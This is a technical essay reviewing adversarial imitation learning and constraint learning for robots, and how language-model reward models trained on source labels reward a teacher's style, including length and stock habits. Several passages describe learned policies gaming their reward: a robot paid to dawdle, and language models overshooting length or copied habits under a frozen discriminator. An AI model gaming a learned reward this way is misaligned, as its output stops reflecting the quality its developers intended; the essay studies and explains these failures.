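Xu and Denil tested the new loss on a simulated walking figure and on a robot arm that had to lift one object or stack two, using camera images for the discriminator. On the walker, every version of GAIL came close to the expert. On lifting, GAIL without regularisation failed from the start, and GAIL with heavily distorted training images did better. The new loss was faster than both and nearly matched the expert. On stacking, the new loss fell short of the best possible performance but beat GAIL by a wide margin.

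They also checked the discriminators on demonstrations kept out of training. Over the course of the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator classified fewer and fewer of these as successes, although it still recognised the ones it had trained on. The new discriminator classified both sets correctly throughout. In a further test, they changed the shapes of irrelevant objects between the demonstrations and the learner's environment, which gave the discriminator an easy clue to the source. The new loss still did better than GAIL.

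The discriminator classified every run as a failure when η was too low and as a success when it was too high. Xu and Denil chose 0.5 by trial and kept it fixed, though the true share of successes should rise as the learner improves. They acknowledge that the loss only encourages the network to accept some proportion of the learner's data. Which records it accepts depends on the network's own tendencies.

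Even correct labels for success and failure wouldn't remove nuisance features. In an experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training data, each motion usually appeared with a particular background colour. A method that trained classifiers to separate failed from successful states appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, but the white background caused them.

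### Two extra blocks on the table

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper with the same first author as the BabyAI study, introduced TRAIL, a method for dealing with nuisance features. In its simplest test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a red cube, and the discriminator received camera images as input. Each 200-step episode scored one point for every step on which the task was solved, but the learner never received this score. Humans provided 100 demonstrations of each task by controlling the arm.

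TRAIL's closest competitor was GAIL with early stopping, which restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above that episode's median for ten steps in a row, so successes rarely enter the learner's data. TRAIL uses the same early stopping but also restricts what the discriminator can learn. The table shows approximate scores, each the best average in the first 12 hours of training.

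| Task | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the red cube | 165 | 155 |
| Lift it with a blue and a green block also present | 30 | 180 |

The extra blocks were irrelevant to the task, but with only 100 demonstrations, the discriminator could memorise the blocks' starting positions in each demonstration. A new episode would hardly ever repeat one of those arrangements, so the discriminator could identify the learner before the arm moved.

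Two checks support this explanation. In one, Żołna and colleagues started the learner's training episodes with block positions taken from the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer revealed the source. GAIL with early stopping then did much better, even though the evaluation still used new positions. In the other, they collected 25 more human demonstrations and kept them out of training. GAIL's discriminator gave the original demonstrations a probability close to 1 of coming from the expert, but classified the new ones as the learner's. TRAIL's discriminator gave both groups similar scores.

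TRAIL relies on what it calls constraining sets, one from the demonstrations and one from the learner's episodes. Only nuisance features should distinguish the two. It builds and uses them like this:

1. Take the first ten frames of every demonstration and every learner episode. The arm has done almost nothing yet, so any difference between the two sets should be irrelevant to the task.
2. Train the discriminator on the full data as usual.
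3. Measure its accuracy on the early frames. If it gets at least half of them right, reverse the training objective on those frames, which pushes the discriminator to forget whatever it was using.
4. If its accuracy there is below half, leave the early frames out of the objective.

With G for how well the discriminator fits the correct labels, measured by log-likelihood, the training maximises

G(demonstrations, learner) − [1 if early-frame accuracy ≥ ½, otherwise 0] × G(early demonstration frames, early learner frames).

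Using one to 20 early frames worked well, but using more gradually made the results worse. Frames from a randomly moving arm worked about as well as early frames.

TRAIL also solved the lifting task when the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations, a change that hurt GAIL with early stopping. On each of four tasks without added nuisance features, TRAIL reached the expert's level. GAIL with early stopping did worse on all four and failed completely at inserting a block. The two methods differ only in the constraining sets, so this is good evidence that nuisance features matter even in a simulator that appears to have none.

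The constraining sets don't work alone. All these methods also randomly distorted the training images, for example by cropping them or changing their brightness. Without those distortions, TRAIL's score with the extra blocks fell from about 180 to about 10.

A further control shows that a good result on an easy task is weak evidence about the discriminator. Żołna and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a fixed rule that gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every learner frame a reward of 0. On plain lifting, the learner still earned about half as much as with TRAIL, probably because its training memory contained the demonstrations with high rewards. With the extra blocks, it scored less than 5.

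### Knowing which differences to ignore

Engineers usually prevent memorisation by limiting the classifier, for example with a smaller network or a penalty on abrupt changes in its output. These limits don't distinguish relevant from irrelevant information. The discriminator needs to read the red cube's position from the image, and a general limit can't block the positions of the blue and green blocks without also making the red cube's harder to read. If the nuisance feature is easier to read than the features relevant to the task, as overall brightness often is, a stronger limit makes the problem worse. In the TRAIL experiments, spectral normalisation, a standard limit, helped slightly but still failed with the extra blocks. Fixed, random image features combined with early stopping did better and beat behavioural cloning, though not TRAIL.

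TRAIL's designer must supply data in which only the nuisance features differ, but doesn't have to list those features. In the garden, the robot and the owner both start at the gate, so training on the first seconds of each trip would make the classifier ignore shadows, but not a sprinkler that comes on halfway through every evening trip. It could also remove a real rule. If the owner never sets out while the dog is lying by the gate, the evidence for that rule is in the early frames, and TRAIL would train the classifier to ignore it.

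*SeMAIL* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) deals with moving distractions by making a different assumption, that only the parts of the scene that respond to the robot's actions matter. It trains one model of those parts and another of the parts that change regardless, and the discriminator receives only the first. The method came close to expert performance with unrelated videos playing in the background. For learning constraints, though, this assumption can discard too much. The dog moves regardless of what the robot does, but the robot may need to learn to keep away from it.

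Another approach is to train the discriminator on features that don't reveal which environment a video came from. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (2026) reviews methods of this kind. Żołna and colleagues had tried an early version and found it insufficient for their tasks. When the two environments are just "expert" and "learner", hiding the source completely would also hide any difference in behaviour. The 2026 paper's own method replaces the discriminator with a video model trained on the expert, and rewards behaviour to which that model assigns a high probability.

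Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, look for features that remain useful across several settings, such as different experts. Suppose the owner's son also records trips, but in the evening. Shadows then separate the robot's trips from hers but not from his, whereas crossing the flowers separates the robot's trips from both. To favour the second kind of feature, they multiply the classifier's output by a number w. If the classifier is already as good as possible in a given setting, a small change in w away from 1 won't improve it, so the slope of the loss there is zero. Their training objective adds a penalty for any slope that remains:

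classification loss + μ × (slope of the loss at w = 1)².

The constant μ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs settings where the nuisance feature behaves differently. If everyone records in the morning, the shadows will be similar in every setting and the penalty won't exclude them.

On simulated walking and running robots, the penalised version beat the unpenalised one in all 16 comparisons, though many differences were smaller than the reported spread. These tasks contained no deliberately added nuisance feature, so the gains don't show that the penalty removed one. Ovinnikov and Buhmann describe a consistent benefit on a simple navigation task, but their table shows an improvement in only 16 of 32 comparisons. A follow-up, *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024), argues that pooling different experts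 under one label can create false associations, because one person's preferences look like signs of expertise. Its remedy requires data sorted by source.

An engineer can also choose the features directly. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) reduces each image to a few tracked points and infers constraints from them. This removes shadows and backgrounds, but it also loses any constraint that depends on something the points don't capture.

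### Speed limits and perfect discriminators in 2026

Two recent robot studies show how hard it is to prove that a nuisance feature caused a failure. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL in simulation on Klask, a tabletop game in which players move magnetic pegs to hit a ball. The expert's software capped its commands at 0.2 metres per second. The learner's cap was 1.0 metres per second, and it commanded exactly that speed on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator received actions as well as states, so it could have distinguished the learner from the expert by speed alone.

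Sohm and colleagues varied only the distance between peg and ball and found that the discriminator consistently rated shorter distances as more expert-like. But its output changed only from 0.50 to 0.52, and the learner played poorly. They mention the difference in speed as a possible explanation but call the cause confounded. The discriminator was right only 55–60% of the time, which suggests that it wasn't making full use of the speed difference, although they also paused its training whenever its accuracy on the learner's data exceeded 75%. An ICL system with the same recordings might infer a speed limit of 0.2 metres per second, but the recordings wouldn't show whether that limit was a safety rule or a software setting.

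Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, trained a large robot policy to imitate a stronger one at putting objects on a plate. A discriminator that saw states and actions reached 99.8% accuracy within a few steps, but the policy succeeded in 25.4% of trials, compared with 26.2% before training. In a later version, the discriminator didn't see actions and was about 78% accurate, and the policy's success rate was 26.2%, the same as before training. When they kept this discriminator design but used a much higher learning rate for the policy, success rose to 68.8%. High discriminator accuracy didn't guarantee a useful reward, but slow policy updates could explain much of the early failure. Zhu and Wang warn that their variants differ in several settings at once.

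### Shortcuts that grow as the learner improves

Shortcut learning means relying on an easy but irrelevant clue. In a standard example that Ovinnikov and Buhmann cite, an image classifier tells cows from camels by the background and fails when the backgrounds change. Causal confusion is a related problem in imitation, where a policy responds to something that accompanies the expert's action instead of to its cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that shows when the brakes are on. The imitator learns to brake when the light is on, although a hazard on the road caused both the light and the braking.

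Repairs for causal confusion also require outside knowledge. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where humans looked, and *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) assumes a known diagram of which variables affect which. *What Matters, When?* (2026) reviews failures caused by visual distractions and reports that the problem persists for robots that act on camera images.

The images in the cow example stay the same during training, but in GAIL and ICL the learner keeps producing new data. As the learner improves, the differences that were worth learning disappear, so a discriminator that begins with the right features may lose them. Training the robot better therefore helps with the ditch but makes the problem with shadows worse.

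TRAIL's experiments didn't involve constraint learning, but ICL trains its classifier on the same kind of comparison. If the classifier flags long shadows, every evening route to the shed violates the learned constraint. The inner solver can then keep raising the penalty weight λ without finding a permitted route. If the robot can control the nuisance feature, such as its speed, it will instead obey a limit that doesn't exist.

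The term that Anwar and colleagues use to discourage extra prohibitions offers some protection. It penalises a rule against long shadows more than a rule against the flower bed, because the shadow rule flags nearly whole trips. But once the robot stops crossing the flowers, only the shadows still set the latest data apart, and the penalty has to outweigh everything the classifier gains by using them.

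This could easily happen in the example of the lion on the bridge, where the expert walks in the real world and the learner trains in a simulator. A classifier working from camera images could separate the two sources perfectly by the difference between real and simulated light, without using any information about which bridge either of them took.

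## What makes a learned constraint correct, and how to test it

A robot can have a perfect safety record even though the constraint it learned is wrong. If it has learned to avoid long shadows, for example, it may never touch a flower again, because it won't leave the gate in the evening. Whether a learned constraint is correct depends on the standard. Accuracy means that the constraint flags the same states as the true one. Performance means that a policy trained under it is safe and does the job well. Transfer means that it still works with a new task, body or learner. The theorem of Kim and colleagues guarantees only performance, and most experiments have measured only that.

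### Two measurements that can disagree

Suppose the flower bed covers 20 square metres and lies across the quickest route to the shed. The table compares three constraints the robot might have learned.

| Learned constraint | Area flagged | Overlap with the true one | Shed trips that touch flowers | Greenhouse reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bed exactly | 20 m² | 1.00 | 0% | Yes |
| The bed, the gravel path and the ditch | 40 m² | 0.50 | 0% | No |
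| The bed, except a gap of 1 m² | 19 m² | 0.95 | 100% | Yes |

The exact constraint and the one that also bans gravel have the same violation rate and, because the robot crosses the lawn under both, the same travel time. Watching trips to the shed would not show which one the robot was following.

The constraint with the gap has a high overlap but is useless, because the gap is just wide enough for the robot and lies on the quickest route, so the robot drives through it every time. Peng and Billard also point out that such scores treat all forbidden states equally, although those near the boundary generally matter more. An overlap score can also mislead when a constraint forbids too much. In the maze, a constraint with an overlap of 0.71 walled in seven of the ten goals.

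Overlap also requires knowing the true constraint. Nobody knows exactly which rules human drivers follow, so *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds its own constraints to each environment and trains artificial experts to obey them.

### The penalty weight behind a published result

In their 2021 paper, Anwar and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary binary classifier on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for the distance it covers. Their method earned more reward, so they concluded that it had learned the better constraint. Peng and Billard re-ran the original code, also measured the overlap, and found that the two constraints were equally accurate.

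Anwar and colleagues traced the difference in reward to states that the robot and the expert both visit. An ordinary classifier can't distinguish their visits to these states, so it outputs 0.5, and the robot incurs a cost of 0.5 for each such step. Their training objective reduces that cost to zero. Both methods allowed no total cost. Under the classifier, even a robot that copied the expert perfectly for 1,000 steps would accumulate a cost of 500, so the penalty weight λ kept rising.

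A constant penalty on every step wouldn't change which behaviour is best if all runs have the same length, but a network's output is never quite constant. If the network outputs 0.49 for one permitted state and 0.51 for another, their penalties differ by 0.2 when λ is 10 and by 20 when λ is 1,000. Small errors in the classifier can then outweigh the reward for running, which is probably why the robot earned less reward.

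In a control run, Peng and Billard kept the binary classifier but penalized the robot only for states that the classifier gave less than a 0.2 probability of coming from the expert. Shared states, which had a probability of 0.5, were no longer penalized. λ levelled off, and the reward eventually matched that of Anwar and colleagues' method.

This is good evidence that the original comparison measured the solver's settings, at least on this robot. The control is imperfect because a new threshold can also change which states the constraint flags. Training policies under both finished constraints, with a suitable tolerance for each, would have avoided this problem by keeping the constraints unchanged.

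A similar doubt applies to the transfer test in which Anwar and colleagues used a GAIL discriminator as a constraint and the new robots earned very little reward. The discriminator may have forbidden too much, or the solver may have handled its scores badly, and we can't tell which from reward alone.

### What the 2022 benchmark rewards

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* scores each method by its violation rate and the reward its policy collects before it breaks a constraint. The tests cover five simulated robots and a highway-driving task built from recordings of German traffic. No method was consistently best. On the simulated cheetah, the benchmark's own method, VICRL, never broke the constraint, while the method of Anwar and colleagues broke it in 40% of runs. On the two-legged walker, VICRL had fewer violations but collected less reward.

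A learned constraint can lower the violation rate simply by being stricter, as a ban on half the garden would for the robot. When the researchers added a moderate amount of random noise to the robots' motion, the violation rates of two methods fell. They attribute this to the noise making the learned constraints stricter.

The benchmark also includes a 7-by-7 grid, where the learned constraints are easy to compare visually with the true ones. Most of the methods closely matched the expert's policy, but their learned constraints differed significantly from the true ones and were usually too large. The terms meant to discourage extra prohibitions had a limited effect. The grid experiments used policy iteration, a planning method that works well on such small problems, so poor policy learning is unlikely to explain most of the excess.

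In harder tasks, the solver limits what any constraint can achieve. The researchers considered a minimum gap of 60 metres for the highway, following the usual advice to stay two seconds behind the car ahead. Even when they gave the solver that rule directly, the car often left the road to keep its distance, so they settled on 20 metres. With a 60-metre rule, even a perfectly accurate learned constraint would have scored badly. The benchmark therefore also plots the results of a policy trained under the true constraint, and any performance test should include such a policy where the true constraint is known.

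### Constraints in new environments

Yue and colleagues point out that most researchers test a learned constraint only in the environment where they learned it. They compared storing what the expert's behaviour reveals as a constraint with storing it as a reward correction, a fixed amount of reward that the robot loses when it enters a state.

The correction is easier to learn. Its upper bound on the number of samples is lower by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², where the discount factor γ sets how much each later step counts. This factor is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99, but the real difference may be smaller because these are only upper bounds. The constraint learner needs more data because it must estimate whether each action the expert skipped would have earned more reward. In the garden example, this is the information about travel time that the classifier lacked.

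In four small grid worlds, the correction also reached good results sooner in the original environment. In the new environments, the constraints stayed safe but the corrections led to unsafe policies, because the goal reward had risen from 1 to between 2 and 15 and could outweigh a fixed penalty. A test in the original environment would have favoured the method that failed in the new ones. Lindner and colleagues had already shown that it can be impossible to learn a single penalty shared between two tasks, even when the rewards are known.

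These results have limited bearing on artifacts. In the theory, a constraint has to penalise only the skipped actions that would have earned more reward, so the gravel and the ditch need no penalty. The guarantee of good reward in a new environment also assumes that every permitted state gets some minimum share of visits, and the owner's habits would violate that assumption.

In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) tested the transfer of rules about the order of events, such as staying away from blue regions until the robot has reached a green one. Their method uses the same game as Kim and colleagues, but the constraint player searches for a logical formula instead of training a classifier. In two navigation tasks, the new environments were 1.5 times as large and had different regions. In another task, the robot had to put a peg into a hole, which was tilted by at most 10 degrees during learning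 and by 45 or 90 degrees in the new environments. They trained a new policy in each new environment under the transferred formula.

All five competing methods, including those of Anwar and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues, broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of the new runs, except for an imitation method on a surface-wiping task, where the robot often got stuck at the start. These numbers are poor evidence against learned constraints in general, because a classifier that looks at one state at a time can't express "not until", and the competing constraint learners already had high violation rates in the original environments.

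The new method transferred better, but it still broke the rule in 63.3% of runs on the peg task. Most of these violations were slight, and a run counted as failed if even one step broke the rule. Cho and colleagues also attribute the violations to their solver, which can trade small violations for reward. To test the formula separately from the solver, they took one learned formula per task, kept only runs that obeyed it, and counted how many of those broke the true rule.

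| Task | Runs obeying the learned rule that broke the true one | Reward relative to the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid red, and blue until green | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Visit red, green and blue in order | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Wipe a surface | 0% | 0.97 |
| Insert a peg | 11.2% | 0.95 |

This is a useful way to score a constraint when the solver is unreliable. It finds prohibitions that are missing from the formula but not false ones that were added, which could show up only as lost reward. A formula also has the advantage that an engineer can read it. In the first task, the true rule keeps the robot 0.2 units from red and 0.25 from blue, and the learned rule keeps it 0.205 and 0.267 units away.

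### Training a new policy from scratch

To test whether a learned score transfers to a new learner, an engineer freezes the score, discards the policy that trained alongside it, and trains another policy from a random start. Rewards learned by imitation often fail this test, even though the task and the body stay the same.

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on rewards from a GAIL-like method with 100 demonstrations per robot. In the original environment, a new four-legged robot trained on the final reward ended up with a negative score. Three other robots stopped improving well below the expert's level. Older methods trained the policy fully in every round, so each new reward had to work as a training signal. GAIL adjusts the policy only a little each round, so its discriminator needs to be right only about the current learner. A new learner passes through states that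 the current one stopped visiting long ago, and the discriminator may no longer be accurate there.

Their repairs address that dependence on one learner:

1. Keep the runs of all past policies and train the discriminator on them.
2. Train five learners and five discriminators, one for each learner, and average the five scores.
3. Occasionally reset a learner to a random policy, more often early in training than late.

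With these changes, and some smaller ones, new policies did much better. Sapora and colleagues then added a shaping term, which gives a bonus for moving towards promising states. The bonus cancels out over a whole run, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Adding it improved the results again, so part of the remaining gap came from rewards that were hard to learn from, even where they favoured the right behaviour. A failed retraining test therefore doesn't by itself show that the learned reward is wrong.

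Learned rewards do not always fail when new learners are trained on them. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reviews AIRL, an adversarial method that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018. AIRL learns a reward that depends only on the state, so that the reward carries less information about the original robot's physics. Fu and colleagues tested it on new agents and environments. Ni and colleagues reported that new learners trained on the rewards from their own work matched the expert.

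McKinney and colleagues tested rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of short clips. On HalfCheetah, they varied the original learner's total training from one million to eight million steps. The original learner improved with more training, but new learners trained on the resulting reward did worse. The researchers suspect that a well-trained learner produces almost only good clips, so the reward model learns little about a beginner's mistakes. In a simple two-room world, new learners trained on a single reward network did either much better or much worse than the original. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new learner did at least as well as the original.

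*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed reward and learns a correction to it from feedback. New policies trained on the corrected reward came close to the best possible result in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The paper still advises training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies used during the repair, which suggests that the reward remains somewhat tied to those policies.

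All this evidence concerns rewards. ICL has an advantage because the known reward guides a new policy towards the shed, and the learned constraint only has to close off certain routes. But its classifier also has to constrain a succession of learners. If it no longer rules out the flower bed, or its training never covered the seedlings behind the shed, a new policy may drive straight through. Retraining is a good test for such missing prohibitions, but it won't reveal the ban on gravel, because a new policy on the same errand doesn't need the gravel either. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports a similar problem with rewards. In two grid worlds, policies trained on a mistaken learned reward did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true one, although the mistake would have been disastrous in a world with one extra object.

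### Changing the learner

If a flag reflects the learner's own failures, a learner with different failures should produce different flags. That suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the true constraint. It is an inference from the evidence above, not an established procedure:

1. Keep the demonstrations, reward, features, classifier and threshold fixed. Run the whole ICL loop several times, changing only the random seed, and measure the overlap between the resulting constraints.
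2. Replace the learner with one that fails in other ways, and run the loop several times again.
3. Compare the overlap between the two groups with the overlap inside each group.
4. Mark the regions that nearly all runs with one learner flag and hardly any with the other.

If constraints from the same learner overlap by 0.9 and constraints from different learners overlap by 0.6, the choice of learner affects the constraint more than random variation between runs does. In the garden example, the different learners might be a robot that steers badly and one that brakes late.

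| Place | Robot that steers badly | Robot that brakes late | Really forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower bed | Flagged | Flagged | Yes |
| Ditch beside the lawn | Flagged | Not flagged | No |
| Compost heap at the end of the lawn | Not flagged | Flagged | No |
| Gravel path | Flagged | Flagged | No |

The ditch and the compost heap are now suspect, but this isn't proof, because a real prohibition can change as well. For example, if one robot crosses the left end of the flower bed and the other crosses the right end, each loop may flag only the end its own robot crosses.

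The engineer can check this further by training the best available policy in a simulator under only the flags that both learners produced. If the policy earns more reward than the expert, the discarded flags probably included a real prohibition, since a competent expert would have taken the better route if it had been allowed. If the policy earns no more, the discarded flags weren't needed to explain the expert's behaviour on that task. This check works only if the policy is good enough to find a shortcut when one exists.

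The PUCL experiment that replaced a trained policy with a steering formula came close to such a test, but it compared only average scores. Two constraints can overlap equally with the true constraint and still be wrong in different places. The five learners of Sapora and colleagues would allow an easier version of the test, since disagreement among their discriminators is simple to measure. But those learners use the same algorithm and differ mainly by chance, so they are likely to share its systematic faults.

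The test's main weakness is that it misses faults the two robots share. If both robots have smooth wheels and get stuck in mud, both loops will flag the ditch. The gravel stays flagged because both robots learn from the same demonstrations, and finding that mistake takes a new errand. If both practise in the evening, both will learn to avoid long shadows. Demonstrations kept out of training could reveal this if the owner recorded some of them after sunset. The pond's bank also stays flagged. Qadri and colleagues showed that such a flag comes from the expert's physical limits, so only demonstrations from an expert with a different body would change it.

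The second learner should therefore differ from the first as much as possible, for instance by being a planner instead of a trained network. An engineer could even ask a stranger to carry the tools as fast as possible, without giving him any rules. He wouldn't fall into the ditch, but he would probably also keep off the flowers.

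## Reward models that learn to recognise the model's own text

Chatbot developers also train a policy, in this case the language model itself, against a learned score. The score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Sometimes a person picks the better answer. To save money, developers may instead take every preferred answer from a stronger system and every rejected one from a weaker model, often the one they are training. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a data set from Intel in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers and a 13-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the rejected ones. Such labels record only who wrote each answer, like the labels on the owner's trips and the robot's.

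Robotics researchers had already found that a policy can do well against a learned score without doing the task.

### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

GAIL has to convert the discriminator's output into a reward for each step. If D is the probability that the expert produced the step, a common choice is −ln(1 − D), which is never negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed how this can pay a robot to dawdle. Their example has three states, which could be the gate, the lawn and the shed. The expert goes from the gate to the lawn and on to the shed. The learner does the same, but returns to the gate once on the way. A perfect discriminator then produces these rewards:

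| Step | Share of the expert's steps | Share of the learner's steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate to lawn | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Lawn to shed | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.10 |
| Lawn back to gate | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The direct trip earns 1.79, while the trip with the pointless return earns 2.48. The discriminator correctly gives no reward for walking back, but the total is higher because the robot collects the first reward twice. This bias towards long episodes is called survival bias, and Orsini and colleagues later measured it. The other common reward, ln D, is never positive, so it favours short episodes.

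To see how much the reward's sign alone could achieve, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5, so that every step gave a reward of 0.69. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. With no demonstrations and no learned score, the robot reached about a third of the expert's reward and did better than behavioural cloning. But when a robot arm had to reach a block as fast as possible, an always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

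Their fix lets the discriminator also judge what happens after an episode ends. They treat the finished episode as a state that lasts forever and learn a reward for it, so stopping has value if the expert stops too. With this change, the robot arm learned its tasks. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, a 2020 paper, points out that a difficulty remains when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. A single "finished" state doesn't distinguish success, such as arriving at the shed, from failure, such as falling into the pond.

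A language model usually receives one score for the whole answer, so it doesn't get a separate reward for each extra word. It can still learn to write too much because of what the reward model learns from the training pairs.

### The frequency ratio inside a reward model

Suppose the preferred answers come from an expert system and the rejected ones from the model in training. For a given prompt, let E(y) be the share of the expert's answers that are of kind y, and L(y) the share of the model's. Take two kinds of answer, A and B:

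1. The reward model gives them rewards that differ by d = r(A) − r(B). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption, this means that A beats B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)).
2. The expert writes A and the model writes B with frequency E(A)L(B), and A always wins such a pair. The reverse happens with frequency E(B)L(A), and B always wins.
3. These pairs add E(A)L(B) · ln(1 + e^(−d)) + E(B)L(A) · ln(1 + e^d) to the training loss.
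4. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives e^d = E(A)L(B) / (E(B)L(A)).

One reward function satisfies this for every pair of answers at once:

r(y) = ln( E(y) / L(y) ) + c,

where c is the same for all answers to the prompt. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove this for any finite set of answers that both sides sometimes give. It is the score from the garden with its sign reversed, so that a high value now means "more typical of the expert".

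The formula has no term for quality. It gives a high reward to anything the expert does more often than the model, whether that is giving correct proofs or using bullet points.

### How a harmless habit takes over

Developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the original. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, include a proof that the best policy under this objective makes each answer's probability proportional to

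L(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Inserting the reward from the pairwise loss turns this into L(y) × (E(y)/L(y))^(1/β). With β = 1, the L(y) cancels and the new model reproduces the expert's frequencies exactly. With a smaller β, it overshoots those frequencies.

Suppose the expert restates the question at the start of 80% of its answers and the original model does so in 20%. The habit makes the answers neither better nor worse. The expert's odds are 80 to 20, or 4, and the original model's are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The ratio of these odds is 16, so restating the question earns an extra reward of ln 16, about 2.77. After training, the model's odds are 0.25 × 16^(1/β).

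| Penalty weight β | Odds after training | Share of answers with the habit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.25 × 16 = 4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 × 256 = 64 | 98.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 × 65,536 = 16,384 | 99.99% |

At β = 0.5, the model restates the question far more often than the expert does.

Length can go further wrong because, unlike a percentage, it has no upper limit. Suppose the expert's answers average 400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the model's average 300, and both lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. The logarithm of the ratio of these curves is a straight line, so every extra token adds 0.01 to the reward, even at lengths the expert never reaches. Training then moves the average length to 300 + 100/β tokens, which is 400 at β = 1, 500 at β = 0.5 and 1,300 at β = 0.1.

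The reward model in these calculations fits its data perfectly, so the overshoot isn't due to a badly trained network. The calculations assume that the policy reaches its optimum. Real training stops earlier and often rescales the rewards, so the table's figures are not forecasts. Ma et al. and Cai et al. both used a penalty weight of only 0.001.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, built a training method, SPIN, on source labels alone:

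1. The current model answers prompts from the data set on which it was originally fine-tuned.
2. A copy of the model trains to favour the data set's answer over the generated one. There is no separate reward model, because β times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one serves as the reward.
3. The copy becomes the current model, and the process repeats.

Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model and used 50,000 prompts. The model's average score on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with the largest gains in grade-school mathematics and in avoiding common falsehoods. One round did about as well as training the same starting model on 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had rated, and two rounds did better. Training the model further to copy the original data set added less than a point. So comparing the model's text with an expert's can teach real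 skills when the two differ in skill. Chen and colleagues describe the target answers as human data, although they also report that OpenAI's models generated the dialogues.

The paper's example shows how a model can learn a skill and a habit at the same time. Asked how people in Southampton commute, the starting model invented precise percentages. The preferred answer began by saying that it had no access to current data. After one round of training, the model dropped the percentages and opened with nearly the same disclaimer. That is an improvement here, but the training objective would reward the disclaimer just as much on questions where the model knew the answer, if the expert used it more often there too.

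Chen and colleagues prove that each fully trained round changes the model by the formula above, with the previous round's model in place of the original. Each round therefore makes a new comparison, so overshoot can be reversed. Once 98.5% of answers restate the question, the habit is more typical of the model than of the expert, and the next round penalises it. But at β = 0.5, the formula takes the share from 20% to 98.5% and then back to 20%. The share settles at 80% only if β is above 0.5, and with smaller values the swings grow. Chen and colleagues don't do this calculation, but they recommend a larger penalty weight as the model approaches its target. They also trained for only two passes over the data per round and kept the previous round's generated answers in later rounds, both of which should dampen such swings.

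### A frozen discriminator and an updated one

Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) returned to the full adversarial game in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained small open models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its text alone, a process called distillation. In their method, generative adversarial distillation, a discriminator trains on pairs of answers to score GPT-5-Chat's above the small model's. The discriminator's score is the small model's reward, and the discriminator keeps training as the small model changes.

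They also tested a frozen discriminator. They first trained the small model to copy the teacher for one pass over the data, then trained a discriminator on its output for two passes and froze it. Within about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the small model was producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. When the discriminator was updated throughout, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

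The length calculation gives one possible reason, if the teacher's answers were longer on average than the small model's. A frozen discriminator would keep rewarding length after the model's answers had become longer than the teacher's, whereas an updated one would start to penalise it. Extrapolation error could have the same effect, since the frozen discriminator had probably seen few answers that long from either the teacher or the small model. Ye and colleagues also chose their final models partly by whether the answers had an acceptable length, so they still had to monitor length themselves.

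The method's gains were modest but consistent. On the main test set, graded by GPT-4o, the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 50.0 to 52.1, slightly above its teacher's 51.7, while plain copying reached 50.6. Human judges also preferred its answers to those of the copying model. Leaving out the initial training of the 7-billion-parameter student lowered its score from 50.8 to 49.7. The researchers attribute this drop to the discriminator, which could too easily tell the student's answers from the teacher's from the start.

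A reward model used for distillation is partly meant to recognise the teacher's style. This is a fault only when someone treats its score as a measure of quality.

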